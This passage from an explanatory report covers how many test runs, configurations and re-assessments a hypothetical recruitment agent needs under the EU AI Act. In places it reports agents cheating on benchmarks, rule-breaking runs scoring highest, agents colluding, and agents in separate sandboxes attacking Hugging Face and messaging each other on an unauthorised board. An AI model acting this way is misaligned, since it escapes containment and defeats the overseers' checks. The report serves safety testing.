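Here *m* is the number of runs per application, and *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between applications. With *m* at 10 and an assumed *r* of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 545 independent runs. If none fails, they support a claim of at most roughly 1 failure in 180, not 1 in 1,000. The provider would do better to test about 3,000 different applications once each, and separately repeat a smaller set to check how consistent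 the decisions are.

The test applications also have to resemble the ones employers receive. Suppose the agent mishandles 1 in 50 applications that mention a foreign driving licence and makes no other mistakes. If such applications make up 1% of the test set, the agent's failure rate in the test is 1 in 5,000, and it has about a 55% chance of passing. If they make up 10% of the applications an employer receives, the failure rate there is 1 in 500, twice what the provider claimed.

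Even a representative sample can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 2% of applicants write in a dialect that the model handles poorly, 2,995 test applications will include about 60 of theirs, and 60 runs without a failure only support a claim that the group's failure rate is below 5%. To make the 1-in-1,000 claim for that group, the provider needs to test 2,995 of the group's applications. Ten separate groups would require almost 30,000 runs. In recruitment, where unequal treatment is one of the main risks, testing each group separately could increase the number of runs more than any other choice the provider makes.

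Finally, a run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. AISI discovered the incident when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a large public comparison of agents, reports problems found by reading the records of runs. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and some had used the wrong credit card to book flights.

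A high score can be a sign that an agent broke the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on how agents could use data. Those runs included the seven highest scores, so a tester who looked only at scores would have picked a rule-breaking result as the best.

If a grader misses failures at random, the provider can compensate with more runs. With a grader that detects 80% of failures, the provider needs 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995, and with one that detects half, it needs 5,990. More runs don't help if the grader always misses a certain kind of failure, for example because it checks that the agent sent a letter but not what the letter says.

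### What a run costs

Model use is the easiest cost to measure. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs, or "rollouts", with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes a later version of the dataset with 29,923 runs and 54 models. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing from that version because they are expensive to test.

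*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark. The last column below shows the paper's median multiplied by the recruitment agent's 2,995 runs.

| Type of task | Median cost per run | Range | 2,995 runs at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | $0.44 | $0.01–3.61 | $1,300 |
| General assistance | $0.85 | $0.05–17.14 | $2,500 |
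| Software repair | $3.26 | $0.08–32.00 | $9,800 |

Customer service is probably closest to recruitment, since both involve looking up records and writing to people. At the top of its range, 2,995 runs would cost about $10,800. All these costs are approximate. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's maintainers have confirmed three errors in their own archive, and that a program can count a model call twice and still produce a believable cost.

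Costs vary with the scaffold as well as the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a test of different agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the first could reuse more text that the model had already processed. At those rates, 2,995 runs would cost about $240 with the first agent and $5,600 with the second.

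Long tasks cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the price of one pass at several hundred dollars for a fairly cheap benchmark and over $2,200 for one with longer runs. A pass includes each task only once, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

The runs also need a test environment. The recruitment agent cannot be tested on real applicants, so its provider has to build a mailbox, a calendar and an applicant database that behave like real ones and reset to the same state after each run. Seah and colleagues report that the government institutes' tests on fraud and data leaks used simulated tools that could not affect anything outside the test, which made the tests safer but less realistic. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software for the task, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

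A more realistic environment can need more protection. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests to add tighter internet controls and live monitoring. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. A recruitment test is much less dangerous, but its provider must still ensure that a simulated rejection never reaches a real inbox.

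Suitable tasks are harder to find when agents work for longer. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The recruitment provider can write thousands of short test applications, but the provider of an agent that works for days on one assignment may have only a handful of realistic tests. Repeating those tests would not show how the agent handles other assignments.

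Judging the results of the runs may cost more than producing them. If a person needs five minutes to check the 25 actions in one recruitment run, checking 2,995 runs takes about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs about $10,000, over seven times the median cost of model use.

At larger scales, people can read only a small part of the record. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for signs of internet access, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged.

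### Ways to need fewer runs

A provider can save runs through sequential testing, which means checking results as they arrive and stopping once there is enough evidence. This saves the most runs on bad agents. If the test allows no failures, the provider can stop testing an agent that fails once in 100 applications after about 100 runs on average, instead of completing all 2,995. The provider then knows that the agent has failed the test but has only a rough idea of its failure rate. The provider saves no runs on a good agent under the same rule, because the agent still has to complete all of them.

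The provider must also set the stopping rule in advance and count the attempts it abandons. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 applications has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If the provider restarts the test after each failure, up to ten attempts in all, that chance rises to 40%.

Concentrating on risky cases can reduce the number of runs far more. Suppose the provider believes that only unusual applications cause serious mistakes, and that these make up 10% of the total. Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 applications overall then means fewer than 1 in 100 among the unusual ones, which takes 299 clean runs to show instead of 2,995. This reduction depends entirely on the agent never making a serious mistake on the other 90%, and testing that assumption would require most of the runs that were cut.

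Researchers have found ways to choose informative tasks, but mainly for ranking agents. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across his tests, the best selection methods put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of an agent's actual score were less reliable. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agent used a scaffold missing from the earlier data.

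A buyer choosing between two recruitment agents may only need the ranking, but a provider with a failure threshold of 1 in 1,000 needs the actual failure rate. The filter also removes tasks that nearly every agent passes, and a rare failure could easily occur on one of those. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) finds that using only 20% of the tasks in a software benchmark cuts the cost from about $225 to between $41 and $80, but also that how the tasks are chosen affects which failures appear.

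*EarlyEval* describes shortening runs instead by predicting the outcome partway through and stopping once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This works for estimating how often agents complete their tasks, but it is riskier for safety testing. The recruitment agent, for example, sends its letters near the end of a run, so a test that stops once the CV looks correctly scored would miss any letter sent to the wrong person.

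Automated grading doesn't change how many runs are needed, but it reduces the work of grading each one. An ordinary program can check with almost no effort whether every letter went to the applicant whose CV the agent had read, but it cannot judge whether a rejection was fair. A language model can try to judge fairness, but it may make mistakes. In the government institutes' tests on fraud and data leaks, Seah and colleagues had two models judge the runs but relied on human graders for the results.

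A provider can combine these methods by having people read only the runs that a program or model flags. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with the code their agents delivered. They automatically checked every file for two kinds of rule-breaking, read each flagged file, and cleared seven. Reading the flagged files corrected false positives, but it could not reveal violations that the check had missed.

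To estimate how many failures a grader misses, the provider can plant known failures in the test records. If the grader catches all of 59 planted failures, the run-count formula supports a claim that it misses fewer than 5% of failures like those. The provider could allow for these possible misses by raising the 2,995 clean runs to about 3,150. Planting 59 failures takes much less work than having people read every run, but it only tests the grader on mistakes someone has already thought of.

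## How combinations of agents and tools enlarge the testing

The 2,995 clean runs for the recruitment agent support a claim about one configuration. If employers can switch each of its 12 tools on or off, the agent has 2¹², or 4,096, possible configurations, and a thirteenth tool would double that number. Testing all 4,096 to the same standard would take about 12.3 million runs. At $0.44 a run, the median for customer service tasks, model use would cost about $5.4 million. At five minutes a run, people would need about a million hours to check the results.

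### What there is to combine

The on/off settings don't show which agents work together or in what order an agent uses its tools. The five agents form 10 pairs. An agent with 12 tools can call three different ones in 1,320 possible sequences (12 × 11 × 10). If all 25 actions in a run are tool calls, there are about 10²⁷ possible sequences, so nobody could test them all.

Most of these sequences make no difference to safety. The applicant gets the same interview whether the agent reads the job description before or after the calendar. Order matters more when text from a stranger can influence what the agent does with personal data or whom it contacts. If three of the tools take in text from strangers, three others open personal data, and two others act on applicants by sending letters or cancelling interviews, then only 18 (3 × 3 × 2) of the 1,320 sequences lead from a stranger's text through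 personal data to an action that affects an applicant. Some of the other sequences can also do harm, such as sending a rejection before scoring the applicant, so the provider needs a reason for each group of sequences it leaves out of testing.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a way to find unsafe sequences for a particular agent. A language model writes general descriptions of unsafe patterns, varying the length of the tool chain and the kind of user, and then turns them into tests. Starting from descriptions narrows the search, because many tests can express the same pattern. The provider still can't be sure that the model's list of patterns is complete.

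### Seven configurations for 12 tools

Testers of conventional software rarely try every combination of settings either. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the agency's studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two settings caused most software failures, and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. In one of its examples, a fault appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. If no failure depends on more than two settings, testers only need to cover every combination of values for each pair of settings.

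Engineers call a set of configurations a covering array if it includes every possible setting of every pair of tools. The 12 tools form 66 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings: both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on. The seven configurations below cover all 264 settings.

| Configuration | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All 12 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
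| 4 | 1, 5, 9, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 11, 12 |
| 6 | 3, 7, 9, 11 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 10, 12 |

Configuration 1 has all the tools on, so every pair is on together. In the other six, each tool is on exactly twice, and no two tools are on in the same two configurations. So for any pair, some configuration has only the first tool on and another has only the second. At least one of the two is on in at most four of the six configurations, so both are off in at least two.

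Six configurations would not be enough. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, give a formula that mathematicians proved in 1973. With *m* configurations, the largest number of on/off tools whose pairs can all be covered is:

*C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1)*

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of *m*, rounded down. Six configurations can cover 10 tools, seven can cover 15, and eight can cover 35. The number of configurations needed grows very slowly, even though the number of possible settings doubles with each added tool.

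NIST warns that testing pairs of settings is not enough, because many failures occur only when three or more conditions combine. It recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. Choi and colleagues also describe an array of 24 configurations that covers every way of turning any four of 12 tools on or off. At 2,995 runs per configuration, that would take 71,880 runs, which is a lot for a small company but less than 1% of the 12.3 million needed to test every combination of all 12 tools.

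*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. The array has to leave out configurations that cannot work. For example, the recruitment agent is useless without the applicant database, so the provider would keep that tool on and vary the other 11, which still requires seven configurations.

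### One average or seven separate claims

If the provider spreads 2,995 runs evenly over the seven configurations, each gets about 428. If all are clean, the provider can claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications fail on average across the seven. For any single configuration, 428 clean runs only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 143.

The average can therefore hide a bad configuration. Suppose one configuration fails once in 200 applications and the others never fail. The average is then 1 in 1,400, which meets the requirement, and the agent has about a 12% chance of completing the test without a failure. But an employer that processes 2,000 applications a day with the bad configuration would have about 10 serious mistakes daily.

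To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each configuration separately, the provider needs 2,995 runs without a failure in each of the seven, or 20,965 in total. Even then, it has no direct evidence about the other 4,089 configurations and has to assume that failures come from pairs of settings. The average failure rate also depends on which configurations employers use. If nearly all employers choose configuration 5, the provider should probably do most of its testing on that one.

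In a covering array, a pair counts as covered once it has appeared in a test. This works for conventional software because a faulty combination usually fails every time, but an agent may fail only occasionally. If two tools together cause a mistake in 1 of 1,000 runs, the mistake has only about a 35% chance of appearing in 428 runs with both switched on.

### Order, memory and messages between agents

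A covering array can specify which tools are switched on, but not whether the agent will use them or in what order. It can also include a setting for memory on or off, but the agent's behavior may depend on what is in the memory, such as a recruiter's instruction in March to avoid applicants who live far away. Similarly, the array can specify that two agents work together, but not what one will write to the other.

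Researchers have applied combinatorial methods to systems built on language models, though often for purposes other than safety. *STELLAR* (2026) compares its method of finding failures with one that uses combinations of four input features, because covering every combination of its larger feature set is infeasible. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests all 32 on/off combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. When a small model answered questions that required several pieces of information, the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in average scores. Adding the effects of pairs of components made predictions worse for combinations left out of the calculation.

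Liu's result suggests that a provider may be able to predict much of an agent's average performance from its parts. But the main comparison used 100 questions per benchmark and measured how well the agent answered them. A safety failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs could easily go unnoticed in such an experiment.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for safety failures in agents that update their own memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools as they work. For each pair of updates, they tested the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. They counted only pairs where the first three versions were safe and the agent could still do its job. None of the updates came from an attacker.

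| Set of tests | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

Such a failure can happen, for example, when one update adds a person to a group that may use the company's bank accounts and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give that person access to the account. The tests contain different tasks, so the rates in the table differ widely and none of them is a general rate for agents. All the results also come from one model.

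In the last column, every smaller combination was safe, so testing only pairs would have missed all 18 failures. Configuration 1 in the earlier array has every tool on and could reveal similar failures among tools, but only if the agent happened to use the right three together. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei had already found a related weakness of pairwise testing in conventional software. In a network simulator, they looked for deadlocks, in which parts of a system wait for each other indefinitely, and got better results from random tests than from the same number of pairwise tests.

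Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if memory, instructions and tools each have *n* stored items, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations across at least two of these categories. Ten items in each give 1,300 combinations, and one new item adds 120. Twenty items in each give 9,200, and one new item adds 440. An agent that saves something after every application would soon make full testing impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking only the combinations that come up during a run, which moves some of the work from testing to monitoring.

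Existing tests often miss cases simpler than combinations of agents and tools. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points where an agent's ordinary software takes different paths depending on the model's output. Developers had tested every path at only 63 of the 165 points (38%) that handle tool actions, and these were the best-tested category. Test cases for tool calls are fairly easy to write because the calls follow a fixed format, whereas the agent's accumulated context changes as it works and is harder to reproduce.

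### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Mirto and colleagues explain that conventional testing combines evidence about each component with tests of a limited set of interactions. With agents, failures often come from how planning, memory, tools and other agents interact, so testers may learn little about the whole system from this evidence.

Two papers prove mathematically that safe agents can make an unsafe system. In the smallest example in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), two agents each have one of the two capabilities needed to reach a forbidden third. Neither agent can reach it alone, but together they can. The recruitment agent could fail in this way if one sub-agent can read applicants' answers about their health and another can write to their current employers. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs agents that are safe alone on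 every input but unsafe in certain pairs. These proofs show that testing each agent separately can never guarantee a safe system, but they don't show how often real systems fail.

Real systems can fail by losing information at a hand-off. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports experiments that included two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In these experiments, whether an agent chose the wrong answer depended most on whether it could see the original evidence when it decided. In the recruitment example, the CV-screening sub-agent's summary might not mention that a forklift licence has no expiry date, so the scoring sub-agent would not know that anyone needed to ask about it.

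*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a more serious example. A hypothetical hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and each system has passed its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend how much anaesthetic to give. System C watches for signs that patients are getting worse after surgery, and raises the alarm sooner for those System A rated as high-risk. System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

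System A's vendor then releases an update that makes the system's estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update probably doesn't need a new conformity assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that System C treats scores of 60 or more as high-risk. A 78-year-old patient who would have scored 64 now scores 57. The new score may be a better estimate of her chance of dying, but System C now raises the alarm only after a larger change in her vital signs. System B may manage her anaesthetic less cautiously, and System D may receive a late warning when it plans her discharge.

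Nobody has changed Systems B, C or D, and a test of System A alone would show an improvement. To find the problem, somebody has to pass the new scores through all three connections: A to B, A to C, and C to D. Only the hospital has the whole chain, but it may not have the vendors' test data or expertise. CERRE leaves open how the law should divide responsibility in such a case.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

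A group of agents can also fail because of how their goals relate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three such failures. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not, usually harming someone else.

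The report describes an experiment on miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. Researchers trained one to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, following an Indian convention. The two blocked the vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained models failed in only two of 40. Each rule works when everybody follows it, so a test among drivers with the same rule would probably have shown nothing wrong. The recruitment agent could have the same problem if one sub-agent writes 3 April as 03/04 and another reads it as 4 March.

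The evidence on conflict comes from a test called GovSim, in which language models share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Interview slots are also a shared resource. If applicants' agents reserve every free slot and cancel most of them later, each applicant gains some flexibility, but the calendar becomes useless to everyone else.

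On collusion, the report cites German petrol stations that began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The evidence comes from real markets, but the software was much simpler than today's agents. Collusion could also undermine safety testing. When a provider uses one agent to check another's letters, the check works only if the two don't cooperate to hide mistakes.

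The experiments on driving and shared resources used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates probably don't apply to current agents. According to the 2025 report, miscoordination is likely to decrease as agents get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is recent evidence of unwanted cooperation between agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title that the agents were in separate sandboxes,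 which are test environments intended to keep them apart.

A test of one agent could not have shown this cooperation, because there would have been no other agent to communicate with. The incident shows that a provider needs to test whether its agents are really separate, even if they are supposed to have no contact, though a single incident can't show how often this happens.

### How many combinations a provider can remove

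A provider can avoid much of this testing by making most combinations impossible. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the language model. If the scoring sub-agent tries to send an email, the surrounding software blocks the call regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

A provider could give each of the four sub-agents three tools of its own and the orchestrator none, which would allow 12 of the 60 possible permissions and deny 48. If each sub-agent also works only once, in a fixed order, the number of possible three-tool sequences falls from 1,320 to 348. If employers cannot switch tools on or off, the number of configurations falls from 4,096 to one. A provider that offers three packages instead would need 8,985 clean runs in total to make the 1-in-1,000 claim for each of them.

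A fixed structure is also easier to check. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes testing whether each agent is reachable, whether each allowed tool connection works, whether the system blocks each forbidden one, and whether agents can hand over work as intended. The recruitment agent would have 5 agents, 12 allowed connections, 48 forbidden ones and 4 hand-offs, or 69 items to test. A thirteenth tool would add five items instead of doubling the list.

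Many of these checks need only one run each. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) replaces the model's output with prepared responses, so the surrounding software behaves the same way each time. The provider can then have the scoring sub-agent request an email and confirm that the software refuses. The remaining configuration still needs 2,995 runs, because prepared responses can't show how often the real model rejects a qualified applicant.

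Fixed hand-offs have a similar limit. If the screening sub-agent can pass on only a licence type and an expiry date, an applicant can't use a CV to send hidden instructions to the scoring sub-agent. But a narrow format can also remove evidence the scoring sub-agent needs, as with the missing expiry date. The meaning of the data can also change while the format stays the same. In CERRE's hospital, System A could keep sending the same kind of score after the update, and the other systems would still misread it.

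The restrictions also have to work in practice. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages even though they were supposed to have no connection. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Connecting systems can create further gaps, even if each system is secure by itself. *AgentRFC* (2026) gives the example of a server that passes on content from a second server without checking it, so the user trusts a source they may not know about.

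A provider can only impose these restrictions on agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The recruitment company can control its own five agents. It can agree on a format with an employer's calendar supplier, but it can't choose the agent an applicant uses to answer the company's questions, and that agent may change from one day to the next.

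## How often changes require renewed assessment

Every change to an agent's model, tools or instructions creates a new configuration, so earlier clean runs become weaker evidence of safety. The last factor in the testing formula, re-tests per year, accounts for this. To estimate it, a provider has to judge whether a change legally creates a new system that needs a new conformity assessment, and how many tests to repeat even if it doesn't.

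### What changes after release

CERRE sorts changes to AI systems into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation's oversight arrangements. The table gives invented examples of changes to the recruitment agent at each layer.

| Part | Example of a change | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer version replaces the current one | Model developer or provider |
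| Instructions | A new rule tells the agent how to treat career breaks | Provider |
| Tools | The agent gains a browser to check licences | Provider |
| Permissions | The calendar tool can now cancel interviews | Employer |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about a manager's preferences | The agent |
| Safeguards | A filter for hidden instructions in CVs becomes less strict | Provider |
| Human oversight | Recruiters stop approving rejections | Employer |

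The provider may not hear about some of these changes. According to CERRE, the EU AI Act doesn't appear to require a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The recruitment company would need a clause in its contracts, or software that reports changed settings, to find out that an employer had stopped reviewing rejections.

Model changes are hard to avoid. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the lead in its index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. A provider can ignore most new models, but developers eventually withdraw old ones from their services, so a provider may have to replace a model it is happy with on a date the developer chooses.

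### When a change creates a new system

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under *Article 43*, such a change requires a new conformity assessment even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

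*Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory text, is stricter than the definition in Article 3. It calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after release. A model replacement that the provider planned in its first assessment might therefore require a new assessment under the recital but not under the definition. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the definition should prevail.

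Both texts build on older EU product law, which the Commission explains in a handbook called the Blue Guide. The handbook is not binding, but national authorities rely on it heavily. Nannini and colleagues set out its test for software, under which a change is substantial only if it meets three conditions:

1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
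2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The AI Act's definition is broader, because changing an agent's intended purpose meets it even if the new purpose is no riskier. Nannini and colleagues also find it unclear whether the third condition applies when an installed agent changes its behaviour without a new release. Article 43 removes much of that doubt for AI, because it covers systems that their current deployer continues to use. But somebody still has to identify the change, which is difficult if the agent's behaviour shifts a little every week.

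The Blue Guide also limits the work involved in a new assessment. As CERRE explains, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documentation for aspects that the modification did not affect. This helps most when a product has separate parts. If the recruitment company changes the layout of its interview letters, it probably doesn't have to repeat the CV-screening tests, whereas replacing the model may change all 25 actions in a run.

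An agent released before 2 December 2027 loses its exemption from the high-risk duties once its design changes significantly after that date. This gives providers a reason to delay revisions, including some that would make an agent safer.

*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. In September, the Commission's *AI Act* overview listed guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on substantial modification.

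### Retraining, new weights and a new model

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the software to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider of the modified system.

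CERRE then considers smaller changes. In one, the HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This may shift results between demographic groups, even though the data are of the same kind as before and the change looks like maintenance. For example, the share of wrong decisions could rise from 1% to 5% among the 2% of applicants who write in a particular dialect, and fall from 1% to 0.92% among everyone else. The overall share would stay at 1%, so a provider that checks only the average would miss that the system now treats one group much worse.

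In another variant, the department changes the weights of the scoring criteria and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. The code and the training data stay the same, but an applicant's result can change. Suppose the score was originally 70% skills and 30% experience, and applicants needed 60 points. Somebody returning from a long career break with 80 for skills and 30 for experience would have scored 65. With equal weights, the same person scores 55 and is rejected even if the employer lowers the cut-off to 58.

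The vendor could deal with this in its first assessment by limiting the weight for experience to between 20% and 40% and testing that range. If ordinary software calculates the total, the vendor can apply new weights to the scores from earlier test runs without running the agent again. If the weights are part of the language model's instructions, the vendor needs to run the agent again, because the model may not apply them consistently.

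In the last variant, the vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the system's predictions changes significantly. According to CERRE, whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment provided for such an update or the exemption for continued learning covers it.

The provider therefore has some control over how often it needs a new assessment. A broad first assessment takes more work than a narrow one but leaves room for later changes. CERRE points out that this choice also affects who does the work. If the vendor assesses only one set of weights, an employer that chooses another may become responsible for the new assessment.

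Trying the new model on some real applicants would not necessarily avoid these questions. CERRE explains that sending selected users to an updated version could count as either development or deployment of a modified system. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which requires a test plan, registration, informed consent and other safeguards, so the recruitment company could not simply send 5% of applications to a new model.

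It is also unclear whether a series of small changes can together count as a substantial modification. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications", but the adopted definition refers only to "a change". A provider could argue that lawmakers therefore meant each change to be assessed separately, although a court might decide that many small changes can amount to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of the combined effect, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. It would prefer most routine updates to remain outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers don't avoid improving their systems.

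### Adaptation, learning and drift

The changes discussed so far are deliberate, but an agent's behaviour can also change because of what it encounters in use. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen, with different legal consequences.

The recruitment agent adapts as part of its normal operation. It chooses among its 12 documented tools, looks up a job description, and takes account of an applicant's earlier answer in the same run. These actions are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them and assessed their risks.

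Continued learning changes the system itself, for example when the provider lets the model adjust its parameters in response to recruiters' corrections. This may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it. If the first assessment did cover it, the exemption in Article 43 applies, but CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Unplanned drift is the most difficult kind of change. An agent may find a new way to combine its tools, take on tasks outside its documented purpose, or build up memories that gradually change its decisions. Suppose the recruitment agent saves an accurate note whenever a manager cancels an interview. Several of these applicants live far from the warehouse, so the agent starts to treat distance as a reason not to invite people, even though no one has changed its instructions.

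Memory can belong to any of these categories, depending on what the provider planned. A record of one applicant's preferred interview times, which the agent deletes after the interview, is easy to assess beforehand, but a memory that collects general lessons about applicants is harder to assess.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. They argue that a provider must be able to show that the agent still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment. A provider that can't detect when the agent leaves those limits can't meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

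Nannini and colleagues present this conclusion as current law, but their paper dates from April 2026, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027. For recruitment agents, the conclusion is better read as a warning about what providers will have to show from then on.

The claim is convincing as a warning about an agent whose provider keeps no record of what is in the agent's memory. It is less convincing if the provider can detect a change in behaviour but not explain it. Article 9 allows probabilistic thresholds, so the provider could argue that regular tests show an acceptable error rate even though nobody can trace every decision to its cause. It is uncertain whether authorities would accept that argument, because logging and human oversight are separate requirements.

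The paper is also inconsistent about whether providers can solve the problem. Its main text describes minimum measures that would combine saved versions of the agent's state with monitoring and thresholds. But according to a footnote, no one has yet published the evaluation methods needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems. If the footnote is right, the recruitment agent's provider could keep excellent records and still be unable to prove compliance.

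The simplest solution is to limit how much the agent can drift. If the provider clears the agent's memory after every application and doesn't let the model learn in use, a note about one applicant can't affect the next. But the agent would also lose useful information, such as that the warehouse gate is closed on Fridays. The provider could have a person approve such facts and add them to the instructions, so that these changes are documented rather than unplanned.

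### Plans for future changes

A provider can describe future changes in its first assessment and specify how it will test them. These details go in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV, which Article 43 refers to.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed system. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications to market a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer wants to make. The second is a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of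 all the changes together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device meets the criteria. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from additional scanners. The software would still have the same purpose, and the company could test each version on X-rays in which doctors had already identified any fractures.

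The recruitment company could write a similar plan, with a newer version of the same developer's model as the planned change. The protocol might require 2,995 clean runs, separate tests for groups of applicants, and a review of every test application on which the old and new models disagree. If the new model failed, the company would keep the old one for as long as its developer offered it.

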